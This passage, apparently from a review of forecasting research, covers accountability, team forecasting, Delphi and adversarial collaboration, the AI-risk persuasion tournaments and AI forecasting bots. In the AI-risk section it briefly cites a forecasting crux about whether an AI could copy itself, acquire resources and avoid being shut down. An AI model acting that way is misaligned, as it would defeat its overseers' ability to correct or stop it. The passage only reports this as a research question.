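Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) tried a similar remedy for the biased reading of studies seen in the 1979 death-penalty experiment. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These participants didn't favour the study on their own side, and their opinions didn't become more extreme. A second experiment, about the questions people ask when testing a guess about someone's personality, gave similar results. Neither experiment measured calibration, because the participants weren't giving probabilities for events with known outcomes.

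Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not just the opposite one, also reduced bias, apparently because it prompted people to think of other alternatives. But asking for too many alternatives can increase bias. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was predictable all along. People who had to list ten ways things could have gone differently showed more of this bias than people who had to list two. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely. A critic who demands a long list of objections could therefore leave a forecaster more confident.

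Results for real forecasts are mixed. Stephen Hoch (1985) asked business students to predict how their job searches would go. Writing down reasons why an outcome might not happen made their predictions more accurate, while writing down reasons why it might happen had no effect. But asking lawyers to list reasons why they might not achieve their goals in their cases did not improve their calibration. The lawyers may have been more committed to their cases than quiz participants are to their answers.

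*Known Unknowns* (2015) describes two remedies for overconfidence that worked in research on biased reasoning: considering the alternative, and appointing a devil's advocate, a team member who argues for the alternative. It also tests a third, having people list what they don't know before giving a probability. This reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative did, and it lowered confidence only on topics where people had been overconfident. This matters because a method that lowers confidence everywhere will harm a forecaster who already hedges too much.

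### Explaining how something could happen

Explaining a possible event tends to make it seem more likely, as Derek Koehler showed in a 1991 review. In one experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues (1977) gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. The researchers then told them that the event was invented and that nobody knew what had really happened to the patient. People still rated the event as more likely than those who had not explained it did. John Carroll (1978) had people imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election, and each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did.

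Koehler proposes that a person has to assume temporarily that an event will happen to explain it. The assumption affects how they interpret the evidence and what further evidence they look for, and they don't fully undo these effects.

The extra confidence can't have come from anything the participants knew about the event, since the experimenters chose which event each group would explain. This violates the martingale property, because anyone who knew the assignment could predict which way the probabilities would move. Similarly, a critic who asks how a ceasefire might collapse could raise the forecaster's probability of collapse without supplying any information. Considering the opposite may work the same way. If so, it corrects one bias with another, and could bias a forecaster who had no bias before.

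### Reasons for an audience

The people in these experiments did not have to defend their reasons to anyone. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify one's views to others. Philip Tetlock, who later helped run large forecasting tournaments, did much of the early research on it.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real test-takers had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire. The participants then predicted the same people's answers to 16 more items and stated their confidence. Some knew before seeing any answers that they would have to justify their impressions and predictions. Others learned this only after reading the first 16 answers, and the rest never had to justify anything. Those who knew from the start made more accurate predictions and had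 more realistic confidence than both other groups. People who learned later had read the same answers and faced the same audience, so the improvement depended on knowing before reading the answers.

In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) attribute the gains in both accuracy and confidence to more complex thinking. Accuracy doesn't always improve, however. Ruscio's *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction* reports an experiment in which 112 people made clinical predictions. Accountability improved their confidence judgments under certain conditions but had no relation to accuracy.

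Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested when accountability makes people self-critical. They asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half of the groups wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating an opinion, and the other half stated an opinion first.

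Raters scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the person saw only one side of the issue, and 3 means they recognised competing considerations without connecting them. The opinion scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinion stated first | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, opinion stated first |
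|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Thoughts were most complex among people who wrote them down before stating an opinion and didn't know their audience's views. Tetlock and colleagues call this pre-emptive self-criticism, in which people look for possible objections before taking a position. People who knew the audience's views shifted their opinions towards those views. People who had already stated an opinion wrote simpler thoughts that defended it, which Tetlock and colleagues call defensive bolstering. Stating an opinion first did not have this effect on people whose answers were anonymous.

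AI forecasters that state a probability and then defend it to a critic work in the same order as the people who became defensive, who stated their opinions before explaining them. However, those people knew about the audience before they stated their opinions. They may have thought self-critically while choosing an opinion and then written a one-sided defence. The experiment measured only what they wrote afterwards, so it shows that a rationale written after the opinion is a poor record of someone's thinking, but it doesn't show that the thinking was poor.

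The effects were also modest. Even the most self-critical group averaged about 2, below the level at which a person clearly recognises two sides. Since questions about the death penalty have no right answers, the experiment can't show whether complex thinking leads to better judgments.

Tetlock and Boettger found a case in which having to justify predictions made them worse. They asked 160 students to predict either another student's grades or whether a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Some saw only useful information, such as that the student studied three hours a week. Others also saw irrelevant facts, such as how often he played tennis. Irrelevant facts tend to make people's predictions less extreme, which is called the dilution effect, and students who expected to justify their predictions showed more of it. They also responded more strongly than other students to additional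 useful information, so caution alone doesn't explain this. They used more of everything they read but were no better at telling what was relevant. A critic who raises many weak considerations could similarly pull a forecaster's good forecasts towards the middle, which might reduce overconfidence but would also make the forecasts worse at separating events that happen from those that don't.

Conforming to an audience can do similar damage. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt the audience's view and then return to their own once the audience has gone. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which advertising agency staff sometimes emphasised information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A forecaster who agrees with a critic may therefore have learned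 from the criticism or may only be giving in.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that only a few kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People need to learn about it before they form an opinion, and they should not know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is more interested in how people reach a judgment than in what they conclude, and has a legitimate reason to ask. A later summary in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* supports the point about timing and adds that accountability reduces biases that come from overlooking relevant information. This is consistent with its failure to reduce biases that come from using irrelevant information.

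Accountability may not improve every kind of judgment, even when it takes a suitable form. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no significant benefit in judgments of moral character, whether people were held accountable for their reasoning or for their results.

### Answering for the explanation or for the result

In laboratory experiments, people generally do better when they are accountable for their reasoning (process accountability) than for their results (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites an experiment by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) in which process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities. One explanation is that pressure for results makes people anxious without showing them how to improve, while process accountability reassures them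 that a sound method will protect them if they are unlucky.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability didn't know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so they had to think broadly. Employees usually do know, so they can satisfy their evaluators by following approved practice. The comparison may also have been unfair, because participants who answered for their process often expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, which may have made them feel respected, while some who answered for results just received a bonus for accuracy.

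Intelligence agencies also have to choose between judging analysts by their process and judging them by their results. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes American standards for intelligence analysts that mostly concern process, such as stating how reliable the sources are and separating evidence from assumptions. Supporters of such standards argue that analysts can't control events, and that judging them by results encourages them to seek safety in the consensus or find excuses for wrong forecasts. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that under process standards analysts will focus on looking rigorous, and that peer reviewers who think alike will miss one another's errors.

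Chang and colleagues (2017) compared the two regimes in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over ten months from August 2014, 1,850 forecasters worked on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could write justifications and update their probabilities until a question closed. All first took a 90-minute forecasting course that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to a regime, and some also worked in teams.

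Forecasters under outcome accountability answered only for their Brier scores. Those under process accountability received a score from 0 to 100. Half of it came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and including links in justifications. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment. About 11 of them rated each justification from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well it applied the course. A hybrid regime gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

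The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast over 135 questions. On the tournament's 0-to-2 scale, a forecast of 50% on every question would score 0.50.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.41 |

The group with no accountability is a weak baseline. Its members joined through a separate recruitment drive with fewer entry requirements, used a different platform and received no training. The lack of training probably doesn't explain their poor score, because untrained forecasters under outcome accountability scored 0.27, about the same as trained ones. But the groups may have differed in ability or motivation. Chang and colleagues estimate from standardised effect sizes that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability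 did. In Brier points, the improvements are 0.13 and 0.08, a ratio of 1.6, and both are measured against the group with no accountability.

The comparison between the 0.28 and the 0.33 is sounder, because the study randomly assigned what each forecaster was accountable for. The gap between the two groups was smaller for individual forecasters than for averaged forecasts. It was 0.018 in individual Brier scores, and it was not significant when Chang and colleagues used absolute errors instead. One possible reason is that people following the same guidelines made more similar mistakes, so averaging removed fewer of them, though the two analyses also weighted forecasts differently. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, a difference that a one-session laboratory experiment would have missed.

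In this tournament, judging forecasters on their explanations helped their accuracy less than judging them on their results. But the difference may be due to feedback rather than accountability. Forecasters under outcome accountability received accuracy scores whenever a question resolved, about three times a month. Those under process accountability learned how the events turned out, but did not get their detailed Brier scores until the season ended. The hybrid group received both kinds of score, and its members were about as accurate individually as those in the outcome group, as one would expect if frequent accuracy scores explained the difference.

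Forecasters in every group could write justifications, so the experiment also didn't compare explaining with not explaining. Nor did it include a full critic. The raters saw justifications without the probabilities, so they couldn't object that the reasons supported 60% when the forecaster had said 90%. Forecasters received monthly ratings and examples of good justifications, but nobody challenged a particular claim and waited for an answer.

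Chang and colleagues did not report calibration separately from discrimination, so we can't tell whether the process group was more overconfident, more hesitant or less able to tell which events would happen. The average of many forecasts also tends to be too close to 50%, so a group's score partly reflects how boldly its members forecast.

In every group, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, did worse than the others. A habit may stop distinguishing good forecasters once people get credit for displaying it. The result also fits Tetlock's earlier finding about audiences, since these forecasters knew roughly what their evaluators wanted to see.

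Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one chance to design each regime and did not cover every reasonable version. More detailed feedback on reasoning might have helped the process group. The tournament also suited outcome accountability unusually well because it had more than 130 questions, all with clear answers within months. A forecaster working on questions that take ten years to resolve could not learn from results in this way.

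Process accountability produced explanations that were more useful to other people. Raters changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of their readings of justifications from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. Across all groups, about 85% of these changes made the rater's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement per change was similar between groups. The process group's explanations were therefore more persuasive but no less sound. At that rate, a hundred readings would produce about nine helpful changes and 1.6 harmful ones for the process group, compared with seven and 1.2 for the outcome group.

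## Forecasting teams and adversarial collaborations

Chang and colleagues ran their experiment in the fourth year of a forecasting tournament, as part of the Good Judgment Project, a research group led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. In the first three years, the group had randomly assigned some people to forecast alone and others in teams whose members could criticise one another's reasons. The project's results are the best evidence on whether colleagues' criticism improves people's forecasts of real events.

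### What teams added in the Good Judgment Project

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, independent forecasters worked alone, and "crowd-belief" forecasters worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. Teams of up to 25 shared a website where members could post news, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's. The project taught team members how to explain a forecast and give constructive criticism, but they didn't have to agree on a probability. Within each of these three arrangements, some people took a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning and others took no course.

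The crowd-belief forecasters let us separate the effect of discussion from that of seeing other people's numbers. The table gives average first-year Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions open for at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Saw others' numbers, untrained | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
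| Alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' numbers, trained | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, trained | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Untrained people gained almost nothing from seeing the numbers, but they gained a lot from being in a team. For trained people, seeing the numbers made a difference of 0.06 in the last week, more than half of the 0.10 difference between teams and people working alone. The course advised forecasters to average several estimates, which may be why trained people made better use of the numbers.

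Untrained teams had no advantage over the crowd-belief forecasters in the first week. This suggests that they benefited from sharing news as events unfolded, since better reasoning should have helped from the start. The second-year results fit this explanation less well, because untrained teams were already ahead of untrained individuals in the first week (0.38 against 0.46). Team members also revised their forecasts slightly more often, but their advantage remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this. Members who posted more comments were more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), though keen forecasters probably comment more and forecast better.

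Teams had better discrimination in both years. Mellers and colleagues report better calibration for teams only in the second year.

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied calibration over three years, using 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people. They defined confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely, and overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of those outcomes that happened.

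| | Confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Untrained team members were less overconfident than untrained individuals (2.8 points versus 4.3), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that teams improve calibration is weaker than the evidence that they improve accuracy. Team members were about one point more confident than individuals but were right about two points more often. Their overconfidence was therefore lower because they knew more, not because criticism had made them more modest. Training, by contrast, worked mainly by reducing confidence.

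Confidence did not rise faster than accuracy, which suggests that discussion did not mostly produce rationalization. But teams did not fix the most damaging errors. Forecasters claimed to be certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and those forecasts came true only 84% of the time. Accuracy dropped at the top of the scale in all four groups.

Earlier research had led Moore and colleagues to expect that discussion might make overconfidence worse. They suggest that their teams avoided this because the members were strangers who met only online and had no reason to interact except to forecast well. They also say they can't tell which part of teamwork helped. Team members could see each other's news, numbers and criticism, and they also had lessons in group work. No comparison group had everything except the criticism.

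Some of the benefit of teams may come from something like averaging. Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021) divided the tournament's gains in accuracy into more information, less bias and less noise, where noise is random variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. According to a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, teams improved Brier scores by about 0.03 through less noise, and by about 0.01 each through better information and less bias. Averaging independent forecasts also reduces noise, and it doesn't require forecasters to read each other's arguments.

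The project combined individual forecasts before submitting them. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared these combined forecasts with prediction markets in which other participants traded on the same questions. The markets beat a simple average of the forecasts. Team forecasts beat the markets only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result, so discussion didn't remove the need for recalibration.

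The project's most famous result provides little evidence about the effect of discussion. After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, whom it called superforecasters, into five teams of 12. In the last week of a question, these teams scored 0.07, against 0.16 for ordinary teams. But the project had no group of similarly good forecasters working alone for comparison, and the superforecasters also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analyses 743 participants in the same tournament, found that forecasting skill was consistent over time and was related to cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness as well as to training and teamwork.

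### Private estimates before and after discussion

In the tournament, team members could read a colleague's forecast before making their own. Structured protocols prevent this by collecting private estimates first. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the best-known one, Delphi, at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. A typical Delphi exercise has four steps:

1. Each expert privately sends an estimate to a facilitator, sometimes with reasons.
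2. The facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, such as the median and the spread, and may include the reasons.
3. The experts privately revise their estimates.
4. The group repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until the estimates settle, and the facilitator takes the median or mean of the last round.

Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to whoever is most senior or speaks best. It also lets people change their minds more easily, because nobody else knows their first estimate. This could reduce the defensiveness that Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found in people who had already stated an opinion.

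Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi and found it more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Few of these experiments measured calibration. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) measured it in an experiment with probability forecasts. People got more answers right, and their confidence matched their accuracy better, after they received either a summary of other people's numbers or the reasons others had written. People who answered again without feedback didn't improve.

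In the same experiment, majorities also pulled minorities towards their view even when the majority was wrong, and giving reasons instead of numbers didn't prevent it. This is close to the vote counting in Choi and colleagues' theorem. But an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996) suggests that people don't ignore reasons completely. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts less than those who saw only statistics, though their changes were more likely to be improvements.

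The IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds open discussion. Each expert researches the question and gives a private estimate. The facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names, and the experts discuss their evidence, their reasons and what the question means. Each gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. The group doesn't need to reach a consensus.

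Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 future quantities about the Great Barrier Reef. A group's average estimate was almost always better than individual estimates, and the second round improved both. Hemming and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to discussion that cleared up ambiguous wording. Comparing reasons can expose this kind of hidden assumption, because two experts may not otherwise know that they read a question differently.

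Some of IDEA's effect on calibration comes from how the protocol asks for estimates rather than from discussion. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) studied experts' estimates of disease rates and animal populations. When they asked for ranges that were 80% likely to contain the true value, only 52% of the ranges did. When they instead asked for a range and then for the expert's confidence in it, and adjusted the ranges to 80% confidence, 68% did. The new question format cut overconfidence from about 28 percentage points to 12 without any critic.

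### Which groups gain from discussion

Discussion doesn't help every group. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions in 211 teams. Members first answered numerical questions alone, on topics such as distances, historical dates and share prices. The researchers then compared the team's answers after discussion with the average of its members' first answers. Participants nearly always expected discussion to help, but its effects were mixed.

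Groups tended to improve more when their more accurate members were also the more confident ones before the discussion, which Silver and colleagues call collective calibration. They argue that groups tend to follow their most confident members, so a group moves towards the truth if those members know the most and away from it if they don't. Zhu and colleagues' theorem about language models depends on the same link between confidence and accuracy. Discussion may therefore help least when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, which is when forecasters most need help.

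If participants nearly always think a discussion has helped, their satisfaction with a critique procedure is little evidence that it worked.

In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Tom Stafford describes an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) at a live event, where groups of five discussed each question for a minute and agreed on an answer. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual answers. The groups never spoke to each other, so they could make different mistakes. However, the study concerns the accuracy of estimates, and a group can produce a better estimate while becoming too sure of it.

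### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

If groups follow their most confident members, one remedy is to make somebody disagree. Scott Plous (1995) tested this remedy for overconfidence by asking for ranges that people were 90% sure contained the answer to a numerical question. Groups gave ranges that were much too narrow, and appointing a devil's advocate did little to widen them. Combining ranges that people had produced separately worked better. This seems to conflict with Koriat and colleagues' finding that writing an objection improves calibration, but their participants criticised their own answers and chose between two options instead of giving ranges.

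Appointed critics have done better when researchers judged the quality of a group's assumptions. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had groups make recommendations about a business case. Some sought consensus, while others used a devil's advocate who attacked the proposal, or "dialectical inquiry", in which half the group built a rival proposal from opposite assumptions. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of both the devil's advocate and dialectical inquiry groups above those of the consensus groups, and rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry highest. The consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their decisions. But the judges rated written work and didn't check predictions against events, so the higher-rated assumptions may not have meant better forecasts.

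Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared appointed critics with people who really disagreed. In one experiment (2001), a sincere dissenter led others to produce more and better ideas than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In another from the same year, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Listeners may find it easy to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker was told to make it. They may also feel they have considered the other side once someone has argued it.

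Neither experiment measured calibration, so the result is more a reason for concern than evidence of harm. It applies most directly to role-played critics, such as the copy of a model that Ji told to be a skeptic. A critic that disagrees because it has read different evidence would be closer to Nemeth's sincere dissenter.

### Asking opponents to work together

Adversarial collaboration relies on sincere disagreement. People with opposing views agree in advance on a test and on which results would support each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted it as an alternative to exchanges of hostile papers, in which neither side has much reason to admit a mistake.

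Adversarial collaboration works most naturally when data can settle the dispute. In one such collaboration, Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested rival claims about whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, are slower to update their beliefs on evidence. They ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants in total. According to the paper's subtitle, the answer "depends on the question".

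*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) draws on responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, even with data, though they often came to a more nuanced view of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". No one from an abandoned project responded, so these accounts probably make the method look better than it is. One participant thought that having to justify choices to another team helped reveal which ones might seem arbitrary.

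### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Long-run forecasts lack the data that settles such disputes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to the institute, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

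Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about artificial intelligence. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions because nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Those believers also overestimated how worried other people were. Both findings fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades should also make extreme long-range forecasts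 and ordinary short-range ones. And if both sides had already heard the main arguments, repeating them would give neither side a reason to change its mind.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments, so the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had given AI extinction a chance below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk, and most were safety researchers or generalist researchers familiar with AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

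Participants argued on an online forum and had one-hour video calls with someone from the other side every two weeks. In each call they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The cruxes usually had to resolve by 2030. The project collected about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the organisers chose about 11 for ten-minute forecasts, and participants spent about an hour on each of the four most promising.

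The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, almost entirely because six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, shortly before the project began. One mentioned a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no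 reason. The project had no comparison group that followed the news but didn't take part, so it can't show how much of the change came from the discussions.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sides also largely agreed about whether AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

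They disagreed much more about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out others. The exchange exposed assumptions behind the forecasts, as the exposure hypothesis predicts, but participants kept them, and an assumption about how fast the world changes is harder to refute than a factual error such as a misread deadline.

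### How much a crux can explain

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

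This sounds like a failure to find good questions, but the martingale property explains part of it. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two imagined participants to show what a fairly informative question looks like. Suppose that both are considering the same event and give it a 20% chance:

| | Forecast now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
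| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |
| Gap | 24 points | 2.8 points | 29.3 points |

The gap between them would shrink to 2.8 points if the event happened and grow to 29.3 if it didn't. Both give the event a 20% chance, so the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points, the same as now. Two rational people who agree on how likely an event is can't expect learning whether it happens to bring them closer on average. A crux can do that only if they also disagree about how likely the event is, and in the earlier tournament the two sides often gave similar short-term forecasts about AI.

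The wording of a crux also matters. A commenter on the institute's LessWrong announcement asked whether the METR question required an AI only to copy itself or also to break into secured computing clusters, which would be much harder. Two people who read the question differently could give the same probability while disagreeing about what AI can do, or give different probabilities only because of the wording.

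### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. As individuals, however, neither group beat a simple rule that predicted no change or a continuation of current trends.

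Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. These results count against the sceptical side's view of how fast AI would improve, but the four questions reflect the same surprising trend, so they are closer to one test than to four. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than occurred.

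Across all 38 questions, people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought the long-run risks were, so the scores don't show which side to trust about 2100. They also don't show whether the discussions made people more accurate, because they only compare people with each other. Testing that would require scoring each person's forecasts from before and after the discussions.

Even that comparison is impossible for the forecasts about existential catastrophe. The median forecast among concerned participants fell from 25% to 20%, which could have been a correction, a concession to persistent opponents or a reaction to the news. No available score can show which it was, and neither could a single outcome.

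In the Good Judgment Project's first year, forecasters estimated the chance that government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with how often such clashes had happened, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone, although the teams were more accurate overall.

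The cruxes allow a more limited test. Participants recorded how much they would change their forecasts if each event happened, so once the questions resolve in 2030, researchers can check whether they change them by that much.

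## AI systems that defend and revise forecasts of real events

Researchers can isolate the effect of criticism more easily with AI forecasters than with the Good Judgment Project's teams, because a model can answer hundreds of questions twice, before and after it reads someone else's reasons. But the experiments so far are small, and most used models that are now well behind the best.

### How well AI systems now forecast

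The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question for each season. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

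| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The best individual forecasters are still human, but professionals took only six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

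Results on ForecastBench are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, superforecasters last took part in 2024, so this comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time.

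Some of these systems include something like a critic. In Cassi's system, several models make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final number. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't report how the system would score without that step, so its success is weak evidence that the step helps. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring FutureEval tournament, runs several searches in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus repeats this description from the bot's maker but declines to attribute the bot's score to any part of it.

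Bot design seems to matter more than it used to. Metaculus enters its own bots, which all use the same short instructions, and spring 2026 was the first season in which none of them reached the top ten. After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers and concluded that the software built around a model makes a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models. In an earlier survey, from the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus identified combining several forecasts as a good practice, along with having the developer read the bot's reasoning on past questions and improve its instructions. Such a review is a kind of criticism, but it can only help with later questions. These surveys also can't show what caused a good score, and Metaculus warns that many developers don't test their design choices against alternatives.

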